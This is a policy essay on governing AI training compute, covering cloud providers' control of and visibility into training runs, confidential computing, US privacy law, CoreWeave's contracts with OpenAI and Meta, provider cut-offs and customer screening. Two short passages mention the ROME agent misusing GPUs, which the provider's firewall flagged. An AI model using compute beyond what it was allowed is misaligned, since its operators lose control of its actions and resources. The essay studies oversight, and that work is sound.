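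The best argument for the scheme is that the other signatories don't lose revenue when a run is delayed. The scheme would also stop a single executive, or a thief with one person's key, from starting a run in secret. If the same parties had to approve every large developer's runs, OpenAI could pause knowing that its competitors faced the same requirements.

Delay is the most obvious objection. Each week of waiting would cost the example developer about $471,000 if the chips stood idle. But developers plan large runs well ahead, so the parties could review the file while the developer was still preparing the data. The original approval could also cover a restart after a hardware fault. Delay is harder to avoid after a safety pause, when the developer needs a quick answer and the signatories need time to understand what went wrong.

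Deadlock is harder to solve. A quorum prevents one party from blocking a run, but three governments or companies with a shared interest could still block it. A deadline helps only if silence counts as consent, and then an understaffed regulator will approve runs it has never examined. The parties could let another body settle disputes, but that body would have the final say over the run.

The scheme could also leak secrets. A proposal reveals how much compute a developer has, what data it uses and perhaps a new training method. A hash hides all this, but a party that sees only the hash doesn't know what it is approving. Trusted evaluators could instead read the full file on the developer's premises and tell the other signatories only whether it meets the agreed conditions. Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators with access like an employee's would put suitable people in place. But a foreign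 government might not trust them and would probably want its own evaluators inside the company.

A domestic version is therefore much more practical than an international one. Admission control can already check signatures, but an operator's administrators can switch the check off. Ansari rates a version built into the chip as speculative. For now, the second key would be most useful if a cloud provider held it, because the provider can cut off a customer that trains without approval.

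## How control is divided when a cloud provider runs the hardware

A cloud provider that held such a key could use it only on the parts of the cluster it controls. Those parts can be little more than the building and the network, or nearly everything except the training code, depending on what the customer has rented.

### Five ways to obtain the example cluster

A developer that wants to use 1,024 H100s has five main options. It can own both the chips and the data centre. It can own the chips and rent space, power and cooling in someone else's building (colocation). It can rent bare metal. It can rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that the provider creates on its servers with a program called a hypervisor. Or it can give its code, data and settings to a managed training service, and the provider sets up the machines and runs the job.

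| Who controls | Owns chips and building | Owns chips, rents building | Rents bare metal | Rents virtual machines | Uses a managed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Developer | Landlord and developer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware | Developer | Developer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer inside the virtual machine, provider beneath it | Provider |
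| Scheduler | Developer | Developer | Usually developer | Usually developer | Provider |
| User accounts | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, through the provider's login system |
| Data | Developer | Developer | Developer, often on the provider's storage | Developer, often on the provider's storage | Developer, but the provider's software handles it |
| Off switch | Developer | Developer, and landlord for power | Both | Both | Both |

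The exact boundaries vary, and providers publish them as "shared responsibility models". CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, lists the client's duties and its own in its *Shared Responsibility Model*.

A cloud provider keeps some control over the bare-metal servers it rents out. It can stop a virtual machine through the hypervisor, but a bare-metal server may not have one. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that on such servers a separate controller is connected privately to the main board. AWS can therefore start, stop or reset the server whatever operating system the customer has installed. AWS also continuously monitors and verifies the hardware and firmware.

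The provider also keeps control of its network, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out. At CoreWeave, networking and security run on a separate processor on each server's network card, which also exports logs and measurements. An engineer with full control of the operating system should therefore be unable to switch them off.

CoreWeave also runs part of the software on its bare-metal clusters. Customers choose their network policies and install their own components, but CoreWeave warns that those who tamper with the software it manages often break their connections. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, CoreWeave's staff use purpose-built controllers to set up machines and replace broken ones.

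Managed services give the provider control over more of the system. Under Nvidia's *Shared Responsibility Model* for managed Kubernetes services run by its cloud partners, the partner controls everything from the building to the software that assigns jobs to machines, and the customer manages its containerized applications. A managed training service can leave the customer even less to manage.

In a colocation building, the landlord can lock the door or cut the power but has no login to the machines. Cloud providers can be tenants too. CoreWeave, for example, uses colocation and requires its landlords to meet the common security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for the length of the contract. A developer that rents CoreWeave's servers in such a building therefore depends on a landlord it may never have dealt with.

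### The same training run in three settings

If the developer owns the chips and the building, its administrators can monitor the training run, read the code, set the compute quota, give an engineer access and cancel the job. The electricity supplier can see the load but can't tell what is causing it. Anyone else who wants to know more or to stop the run needs the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

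On rented bare metal, the provider knows that it has assigned 128 servers to one developer, and their traffic and power use will suggest that the developer is training a model, but the provider can't ordinarily read the code. The provider caps consumption by delivering only 1,024 chips, and the developer decides how to divide them. The developer also creates its own user accounts, so it can give another engineer access without telling the provider. Both can stop the run, but the developer can cancel a single job, while the provider has to shut down servers or cut their connections, which also disrupts anything else running on them.

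The provider may have a second source of leverage over the developer if it stores the saved copies of the model. If the provider cut off the account after 60 days, the developer would lose access to the results of about 1.47 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4 million at $2.74 each. A model's parameters are small enough to copy easily, so a careful developer would keep a second set elsewhere.

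With a managed service, the provider knows that training is under way because its own software started the job. That software also handles the code, so encryption and the provider's access rules determine whether the provider's employees can read it. The provider can set a quota for each job, and the developer can usually set a lower one. New engineers need an account in the provider's login system, which the developer approves but the provider can block. Either side can stop a single job without stopping the others.

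### What a provider sees without opening customer data

Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 to find out what providers record. A provider knows a customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the internet addresses from which the customer's users log in. A customer can falsify much of this, but would find it much harder to falsify the number of chips reserved and the hours of use, because the provider assigns the machines itself.

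A provider can use these billing records to calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run. At the H100's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, the example cluster can perform at most about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A provider that doesn't know which format the developer uses can only say that the run stayed below 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it can't tell from the bill alone whether the run reached the threshold.

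Providers also measure power use and the traffic between servers to keep their clusters working. Some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Recording chip activity is harder on bare metal, where the provider generally can't run its own monitoring program in the customer's operating system, but it can measure power and network use without such a program. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to show steady chip use, regular exchanges between servers and little traffic to the internet. Software can classify jobs by these patterns, though it makes errors.

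The description fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026. A model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks and may use tools outside the cluster, so the run could look partly like a service answering users. But unusual outside traffic can also be a warning, as when a cloud provider's firewall gave the first sign that the ROME agent was misusing GPUs.

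A provider normally can't see the code, training data or settings. It would therefore have little chance of telling the approved coding run in the earlier example from the unapproved one on customers' messages, since both would use the same chips for about the same time and produce similar power and traffic patterns. It also wouldn't learn whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not check such details without direct access to the customer's code or data.

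### What confidential computing changes

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read it. Confidential computing protects the data during use by processing it in a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that other software can't read. Processors from Intel and AMD have one, and so does the H100.

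Once an attestation confirms the software in the protected area, the customer releases the key that decrypts its code and data. The code and data are readable only inside that area, and anything that leaves it has to be encrypted again. For the example run, this would have to work on all 1,024 chips, and the traffic between the 128 servers would also need encryption because it crosses the provider's network.

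Some protections don't require the customer to turn anything on. AWS (2026) says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, but that its own design gives employees no way to log in to a host server or read a customer's memory, and limits maintenance staff to a small set of logged commands. It adds that the security firm NCC Group confirmed these claims in a 2023 review and that the restrictions are part of its service terms. This makes the claims more credible than a promise alone, but NCC Group reviewed the design, so customers still have to trust that AWS runs what the firm reviewed.

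Confidential computing hides very little of what the provider needs for billing. The provider still knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer has reserved, and how much power and network traffic those chips use. It can also turn a customer away, switch off the servers or block access to the encrypted storage. A provider that can't read the code can therefore stop the example run as easily as one that can, but it is less likely to know whether it should.

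The same hardware could also help the provider check a customer's claims. With the customer's permission, it could produce a signed statement that a training run used a certain dataset, or that a model passed a certain test, without revealing anything else. A provider or regulator could require that statement as a condition of service. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such methods in production, and that methods for training runs were less developed than those for finished models. One proposal for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

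### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries, as they already use banks to detect money laundering. They give providers four roles. A securer protects models and data from theft. A record keeper stores information about customers and their use of compute. A verifier checks who the customers are and whether they use compute as declared. An enforcer restricts or ends access when someone breaks the rules.

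Cloud providers already provide security, within limits. Heim and colleagues think that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. The provider can do most in a managed service because it maintains the operating system. On bare metal and virtual machines, an attacker can get in through software the customer has not updated, however well the provider secures the building. A colocation landlord secures little beyond the premises.

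Record keeping needs hardly any new technology and works for all three kinds of rental. A managed service can record individual jobs, while bare-metal records mainly show which servers a customer had and for how long. A landlord's records are much weaker, because the landlord may know how much power a tenant draws but not which chips draw it.

Some things are easier for a provider to verify than others. Heim and colleagues think providers can already estimate the compute used, and can probably confirm a large customer's identity and recognise large-scale pretraining. Identifying the type of job is easier in a managed service, where the customer tells the provider what to run. On bare metal and virtual machines, the provider has to infer the type of job from outside, and a colocation landlord can verify almost nothing about it.

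In any rental, the provider can easily cut off a whole account, as providers already do when customers don't pay. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider that discovered a prohibited model on bare metal would have to stop whole servers, and a landlord might have to cut power to the developer's entire installation. Of the five arrangements, only a managed service lets an outsider stop one job without interrupting others.

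All four roles become problematic when the developer owns its data centre. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules there too, so that Google or Meta could not escape them by calling its use of compute internal. But the company would then keep records on itself, verify its own statements and cut off its own training runs. They warn that a developer and a provider in the same company have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. I think this is the most serious gap in the proposal, because some of the largest developers train on their own machines.

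A cloud provider isn't necessarily independent of the customers whose compute use it oversees. One that earns as much from a single customer as SpaceX does from Anthropic has good reason to overlook a violation. A start-up that rents 1,024 chips has far less influence over its provider. Without a legal duty to treat both alike, providers would probably enforce the rules most strictly against small customers, even though their training runs matter least.

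### What providers promise not to look at

In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lu examines whether the US government could require cloud providers to monitor their customers' computing more closely. She begins with what Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise their customers.

Microsoft, AWS and Google all offer encryption and confidential computing. Microsoft and AWS customers can keep their own encryption keys, so the provider holds data it can't read. AWS says it won't use customer content without consent and discloses it only when a law or binding order requires it to. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it neither builds backdoors nor gives governments its encryption keys. Google's terms are less explicit and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. CoreWeave, which Lu doesn't discuss, says it accesses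 customer data only as needed for critical operations, which leaves it some discretion over what is critical.

A law requiring providers to inspect training data would therefore conflict with both their contracts and their technology. A provider without the key could comply only by building a way around its own encryption. Lu argues that forcing it to write such software would probably violate the First Amendment's ban on compelled speech, since US courts have treated some computer code as speech. That is contestable, because courts also treat purely functional code as unprotected. She expects courts to accept a duty to report plain facts, such as the chips used and the length of a run.

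### When monitoring becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so a private provider that inspected the example run for its own reasons would not violate it, though it might break its contract with the developer. If the provider inspected the run mainly to help the government, a court could treat it as a government agent, and the search would then normally need a warrant.

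Appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company acts as a government agent when it searches files. The tests consider how far the government controlled or compelled the search and why the company did it. Most of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no law had compelled the scan.

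Lu applies this to a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required providers to report foreign customers' training of large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. She concludes that the rule would not have made providers government agents, because it covered what they knew and did not order them to search. A law that ordered them to scan training data would probably make them government agents. Providers don't appear to scan training data now, so it would be hard for them to claim a business reason of their own for doing it. They could answer that their terms already forbid malicious use and that they have an interest in enforcing those terms.

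Automated monitoring also makes it less clear when officials need a warrant. The government may repeat a company's private search without one, but may not go beyond that search. If software flags the example run and no employee looks at the data, officials who then open the data may learn more than the provider did. In the child-abuse cases, two appeals courts have held that opening a flagged file went beyond the company's search, and two have held that it did not.

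The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu cites the reply that anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a strong key.

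A further obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Lu thinks the doctrine covers records of compute purchased and used, so the government could obtain them without a warrant, but does not cover encrypted content.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the second half of that conclusion. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it ruled six to three that police carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location history from Google. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, contrasting location data with phone numbers and bank records. It also compared the location history to emails and documents, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when Google stores them. That comparison doesn't depend on encryption,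 so the dispute between Kerr and his critics may now matter less.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a test of whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the customer shared them because it wanted the company to see or use them. A developer expects its provider to count GPU-hours, so those records remain easy for the government to obtain. The developer doesn't store training data for the provider to read, which favours protecting them. But the case was about the intimate details that a person's movements reveal. Medical records in a training set are at least as sensitive, while a company's training code may not be sensitive in that way. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests*, the ruling should help businesses resist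 broad demands for digital records, but no court has tested this for AI training data.

The provider needs power and traffic measurements to run its network, which makes them resemble phone records. But if they are detailed enough, they might reveal how a new training method works.

The government could also argue that customers agreed to monitoring when they accepted the terms of service. Courts disagree about this. One held that a Microsoft user had consented to a scan of his files, while another held that an email provider's right of access did not end its customers' privacy. Lu doubts that the current terms of the three big providers would count as consent, because they describe customers as controlling their data and don't mention monitoring for the police. Clearer terms could count, especially for an AI developer whose lawyers negotiate the contract, since it would have less excuse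 than a consumer for not having read them.

This would mainly hinder routine inspection of every customer's content. The government could still investigate a particular run with a warrant.

### Monitoring or privacy

The best reason to have providers monitor training is that regulators otherwise rely largely on what developers report about themselves. A developer can understate the size of a run to avoid a rule, but it can't easily change the provider's record of the machines it rented. Providers already keep most of that record for billing, and only a few customers rent enough chips to train the largest models, so monitoring would add little work. After an accident, the record would also help investigators find out who had trained the model and where.

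Customers have good reasons to resist anything more intrusive. Thieves could use a backdoor built for inspectors to steal a valuable frontier model. Governments may also misuse the access. Heim and colleagues point to a Chinese law that requires citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services, and to US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. Foreign developers might respond by moving to countries with less oversight, where neither the provider nor the regulator would learn anything about their training runs.

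A sensible law would require providers to report large customers' identity and total compute, because the arguments for monitoring are strongest for usage records. It would require a warrant for code and data, where the arguments for privacy are strongest. The drawback, as Lu acknowledges, is that the easiest things to measure are not necessarily the best indicators of danger. A report that a developer used 1,024 chips for 90 days would not show whether the model can help attack a power grid, but the regulator would know which developer to ask.

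Even usage records can be sensitive when the provider is also a competitor. SpaceX, for example, could tell from power use and network traffic that Anthropic had begun a large training run. A law that required more detailed records would reveal more to such a provider, unless the law also barred the provider's AI teams from seeing them.

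## Setting and enforcing the terms of a compute contract

A cloud provider that can shut down a customer's servers may have promised in its contract not to. Most compute contracts are secret, but CoreWeave, a public company, has disclosed contracts with OpenAI and Meta in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with the prices and many of the deadlines blacked out. The OpenAI contract, which Sam Altman signed in May 2025, and the Meta contract are both titled *Master Services Agreement* and share much of their wording. Where they differ, OpenAI usually got the better terms.

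### Capacity, delivery and payment

A developer and a provider first agree on the number and type of machines and the delivery date. Both CoreWeave contracts define a reservation as exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute, so the provider can't lend the example developer's 1,024 H100s to someone else, even when they're idle. This strengthens the developer's position, provided the contract also gives it a remedy for late delivery. Google apparently has such a remedy in its agreement with SpaceX. According to capefearadvisors' reading of the filing in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google could end the deal or take fewer chips for a lower fee if SpaceX missed its September 2026 delivery date. A claim for damages would be a poor substitute because both CoreWeave contracts cap each side's liability and generally exclude lost revenue, so a developer whose product launch slipped by a month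 couldn't recover the missed sales.

CoreWeave may replace OpenAI's hardware with an equivalent but needs OpenAI's written consent to change the technical specification. Under its contract with Meta, CoreWeave may change or remove features if it makes reasonable efforts to notify and consult Meta.

The minimum payment protects the provider. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for reserved capacity whether they use it or not. If the example developer abandoned its run after 60 days, it would still owe about $2 million for the remaining 30 days at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

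Small customers often have to pay before they get any machines. QbitAI's *硅谷AI现状* (2026) reports that some cloud providers now ask start-ups for multi-year contracts, up to 30% of the price in advance, and a guarantor. On a one-year contract for the example cluster at $2.70 per GPU-hour, a 30% deposit would be about $7.3 million, which is more than the 90-day run would cost.

### Exclusivity and first refusal

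Under an exclusivity clause, the developer must buy all its compute from one provider. With a right of first refusal, the developer may look elsewhere but must offer each new order to its existing provider first. Both terms strengthen the provider's position. Exclusivity hurts a developer most when the provider runs short of chips. A right of first refusal restricts the developer less, but it discourages competitors from preparing offers that the existing provider can match.

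In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on that evidence, found that several partnerships restricted how the developer could work with other cloud companies. At least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Under another clause, a developer effectively could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. The terms varied between partnerships, and the documents end in September 2024. The staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

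The partnerships also tied investment to purchases. According to press reports the FTC collected, Amazon first agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. It gives the provider a customer that can't easily leave, and the provider's risk is limited. One provider noted in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could rent the hardware to others or use it itself.

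### Permitted use and resale

Providers list forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) was last updated more than a year before ChatGPT was released. CoreWeave's list isn't exhaustive, and the company reserves the right to act against any use it decides is within the policy's scope. The customer is responsible for everyone who uses its account, with or without permission, even someone who has stolen a password. In its October 2025 policy, since replaced, Google (2025) barred customers from violating other people's legal rights and from letting their own users do so. A developer that trained a model on customers' private messages might well break such a rule.

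An open-ended acceptable use policy gives the provider a great deal of power, but OpenAI negotiated a contract with CoreWeave that removes most of it. If OpenAI or its users break the law or the policy on the rented machines, CoreWeave can only require OpenAI to cover the resulting claims from third parties, and it "shall not have the right to terminate this Agreement" for such use. OpenAI's bill could still be large, because the contract's general cap on liability doesn't apply to these claims. But CoreWeave can demand the money only once a third party has brought a claim, and OpenAI can keep using the machines in the meantime.

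Suppose CoreWeave learned that OpenAI was using its servers to train a model to write malware. CoreWeave could complain, but it couldn't cut OpenAI off on its own judgement, and its duty of confidentiality might limit what it could tell the authorities without being asked. I think this is the most important clause in the contract for anyone hoping that cloud providers will police AI training.

Meta has less protection than OpenAI. Any use that violates CoreWeave's policy breaches Meta's contract, and CoreWeave can terminate if the breach is material and Meta doesn't fix it in time. Meta's contract also refers to the policy on CoreWeave's website, which suggests that CoreWeave can update it, whereas OpenAI is bound by the version attached to its contract.

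Both contracts forbid the customer from renting out the service without CoreWeave's agreement. This prevents customers from undercutting CoreWeave with its own machines and lets it know which company is responsible for them. OpenAI may sell products that run on the servers, such as ChatGPT, but not the servers themselves. The restriction also makes it harder for a customer to offset the minimum payment. If the example developer finished a month early, it couldn't recover any of the remaining $2 million by renting out the chips unless the provider agreed.

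### Data, audit and the right to end the service

The two CoreWeave contracts differ most on what the provider may see and when it may stop the service.

| | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave may access customer data | Only to comply with the law or a legal demand, after written notice | To provide the service or as the law requires |
| CoreWeave may collect usage statistics | Only on its own performance, such as uptime and capacity utilisation | For any internal purpose, if they don't identify Meta |
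| CoreWeave may suspend the service | For non-payment, legal orders, agreed maintenance or events beyond its control | Also for emergency maintenance and network security, at its own discretion |
| Data at the end | CoreWeave keeps none, subject to the law | Meta exports what it needs, and CoreWeave deletes the rest on request |

Limits on the compute provider's access to data strengthen the developer's position. OpenAI's contract also states that CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to examine OpenAI's data for material that is subject to particular legal requirements. The corresponding sentence in Meta's contract omits "(or right)", which leaves room to argue that the provider may make such an inspection.

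Audit rights in such contracts mostly protect the customer. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses, as long as it gives CoreWeave the results. The main text of their contract gives CoreWeave no matching right to inspect what OpenAI runs. A provider that wanted to check how a developer uses its compute would have to negotiate that right before signing.

Suspension clauses normally favour the provider, but the one in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave mainly protects OpenAI. CoreWeave can suspend the service only for non-payment, under a legal order, with OpenAI's agreement or because of an event beyond CoreWeave's control. If a court or the police order a suspension, CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge it if OpenAI wants to. An outsider who wanted to stop an OpenAI training run at CoreWeave would therefore have a much better chance by going to a regulator than by complaining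 to CoreWeave. OpenAI also stops paying while the service is suspended, unless its own breach was the sole cause of a legal order. On the example cluster, a provider with the same terms would lose about $67,000 a day by suspending the customer.

A termination clause can favor either side, depending on who has to pay. If CoreWeave terminates Meta's contract because of a breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earns by renting the machines to someone else. Under such a clause, if the example provider terminated the contract after 60 days, the developer would owe $2 million for the remaining 30. If the provider rented the machines to another customer at the same price ten days later, the debt would fall to about $673,000.

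OpenAI also gets a transition period after termination, during which CoreWeave keeps the machines running and OpenAI keeps paying. CoreWeave redacted the length of this period. For a developer in the middle of a training run, the extra time is worth more than a refund, because the developer may be able to finish the run or at least move it.

A developer whose contract has no transition period should start copying its data elsewhere well before the contract ends, because a large training dataset can take a long time to move. Some providers also charge "egress fees" for taking data out of their cloud.

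### How control has shifted in the largest partnerships

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer only for OpenAI. The two companies confirmed the arrangement in 2023. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. Two months later OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave for dedicated capacity. CoreWeave (2025) valued the contract at up to $11.9 billion, and OpenAI was to receive $350 million of CoreWeave stock as part of the deal. By September CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at about $22.4 billion.

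Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In effect, Microsoft exchanged its influence over where OpenAI bought compute for a guaranteed sale. It also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. If OpenAI left before then, Microsoft would lose a customer but could still use OpenAI's models in its own products.

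Anthropic has spread its orders more widely. It named Amazon its primary cloud provider in 2023 and its primary training partner in 2024. It also uses Google's TPUs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a multi-year deal with CoreWeave in April 2026. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner finds no sign that Anthropic has promised anyone exclusivity or given Amazon rights to its technology comparable to Microsoft's at OpenAI.

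Anthropic still can't move its work freely. Amazon and Google rent out their own chips only through their own clouds, and a developer that changes chips has to rewrite the software that works directly with them. Even moving between clouds can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and the FTC found that changes to OpenAI's public code suggested the work was still going on 17 months later. A developer may therefore need months of engineering to move its work even after both companies agree to loosen an exclusivity clause.

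Anthropic's May 2026 agreement with SpaceX gave it access to more than 300 megawatts of capacity and about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic would use the capacity mainly to run Claude for subscribers, so if SpaceX withdrew the capacity, Claude's users would probably notice before Anthropic's training teams did.

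Accounts of the length of Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX differ. SpaceX's filing, which Willison quotes, sets a monthly fee through May 2029 and lets either party leave on 90 days' notice. The headline figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total of the fees for the full term. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that Musk later called the deal a "180-day lease", after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back.

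Musk's account adds a minimum term to the notice period in the filing, so both can be right. At $1.25 billion a month, 90 days' notice guarantees SpaceX about $3.75 billion. Adding an initial 180 days raises that to about $11 billion, before accounting for the lower fees of the first two months. Both figures are far below $45 billion. If the 180 days began in May, they had run out by the end of November, and under both accounts either company has since been able to leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's later orders from SpaceX may have other terms. Neither Musk's posts nor the passage from the filing covers whether SpaceX could suspend Anthropic immediately for a breach.

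### From a complaint to a cut-off

The best-documented cases of a cloud provider cutting off a customer did not involve AI training. In January 2021, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with the American right, from AWS. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

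No provider appears to have publicly stopped a training run because the customer broke its terms. The closest known case is the ROME agent, whose developers dealt with its misuse of GPUs themselves after an alert from the cloud provider's firewall. It is unclear from the public record whether violations are rare or whether providers miss them or settle them quietly.

The two older cases still show the steps a provider would probably follow if someone told it that the example developer was training a model on customers' private messages.

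Providers often first learn of a possible breach from outside the company. Microsoft acted on a newspaper report after its own review had found no evidence of misuse. Amazon could read Parler's posts because they were public, but a training run has no public posts, so the provider would probably depend on a whistleblower.

**Inquiry.** Microsoft hired outside lawyers and examined its own business records, such as invoices and emails, without opening the unit's data. It found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft withdrew services about seven weeks after the report was published. In seven weeks, the example run would be more than half finished. The provider's business records would show only that the developer rented 1,024 GPUs, which is not in dispute, so the provider would have to ask the developer for the run's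 settings. Without an audit clause, the developer could refuse.

A provider usually has to give written notice of a breach and time to fix it, known as a cure period. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence to Parler over several weeks. On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, it gave Parler about a day's notice of suspension. Parler sued, arguing that its contract allowed 30 days to fix a breach. Amazon pointed to other clauses that allowed immediate suspension, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. A developer relying on a cure period should therefore check whether another clause lets the provider suspend service without one.

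**Partial suspension.** Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli military's storage and AI services but kept providing others, including cybersecurity. Partially suspending a training cluster is harder, because switching off even one of the 128 servers would stop the whole run until the developer restarted it without that server. The provider would do better to block new jobs but let the developer retrieve its saved model and data. The developer could then defend itself without losing two months' work, and the provider could still prevent the run from continuing.

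**Termination.** After Amazon stopped hosting Parler, the site was offline for about five weeks until it found another host, even though Amazon had promised to preserve its data so that it could move. A cut-off therefore costs a customer with only one provider far more than the remaining fees. In a shortage, an AI developer could take longer than five weeks to find 1,024 available GPUs elsewhere.

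### Who needs whom

A provider can switch off a cluster within minutes, and a developer needs far longer to replace it. A small developer has little bargaining power to offset this, because the rent for the example run is negligible to a large provider, which in a shortage could find another customer for the chips within days.

A provider also has a lot to lose if it cuts off one of the largest developers. When CoreWeave signed its first contract with OpenAI in March 2025, OpenAI accounted for up to 43% of the committed revenue that CoreWeave then expected. The contract lets CoreWeave name OpenAI as its customer, but not disclose the terms, to the lenders it needs to finance the service, so losing OpenAI could make it harder to borrow. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer can hardly threaten to end the contract, even if the contract allows it.

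Large customers can also crowd out small ones. In an internal document quoted by the FTC, one provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts used a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, "driving hoarding behavior". Another document, from 2023, described start-ups the provider couldn't serve, which needed GPUs for short bursts but couldn't commit to long contracts.

Rising GPU rents make it easier for a provider to replace a customer, while falling rents let a developer demand better terms or leave when its contract expires. SpaceX and Anthropic both accepted this risk when they agreed that either could end their contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can ask for more money or take the machines back if GPUs are scarce, but if they are plentiful, Anthropic can leave and SpaceX has to find another customer.

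Using several providers strengthens the developer's negotiating position because it can place its next order elsewhere. It also protects the company, especially its service to users, which can run across many sites. It protects a single training run less. To move the example run immediately, the developer would need another 1,024 suitable GPUs standing idle, adding $6.1 million and doubling its rent. Keeping copies of the model and data with a second provider and accepting a delay is much cheaper.

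However, providers have a harder time enforcing rules on a developer that uses several of them. If the example developer rented 512 GPUs from each of two companies, each company would see only half of its compute. A developer that one provider has banned can also go to another. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could enforce its own terms but could not stop Amazon from accepting the customer.

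## Screening customers and applying government limits on access

A government can bind every compute provider in its territory, not just the companies that sign a contract. The United States also claims power over chips abroad that contain American technology. Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have restricted how much advanced computing capacity foreign data centres may rent to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. To comply, a provider has to find out who its customers are, who owns them and for whom they train models. Banks make similar checks, which they call know-your-customer (KYC).

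### How a provider screens a new customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a data-centre operator in Malaysia for 1,024 H100s for 90 days. The operator first confirms that the company exists and that the person signing the contract can act for it. It collects the registration documents, the directors' names, an address and the source of the payment, and checks the names against government blacklists such as the US Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. A company founded last month, with no staff and no earlier models, would have to explain why it wants $6 million of computing.

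The operator then traces the company's owners up to the ultimate parent and finds out where it is headquartered. If the Singapore company belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which in turn belongs to a group run from Shanghai, US rules treat the customer as Chinese. Banks often look only for owners with at least 25%, but suppliers doing the export check must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the restricted countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A Chinese investor with a 5% stake doesn't make the customer Chinese, but the operator should have the stake on file. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), reads the rule as covering control as well as ownership, so a small shareholder who appoints most of the directors could matter.

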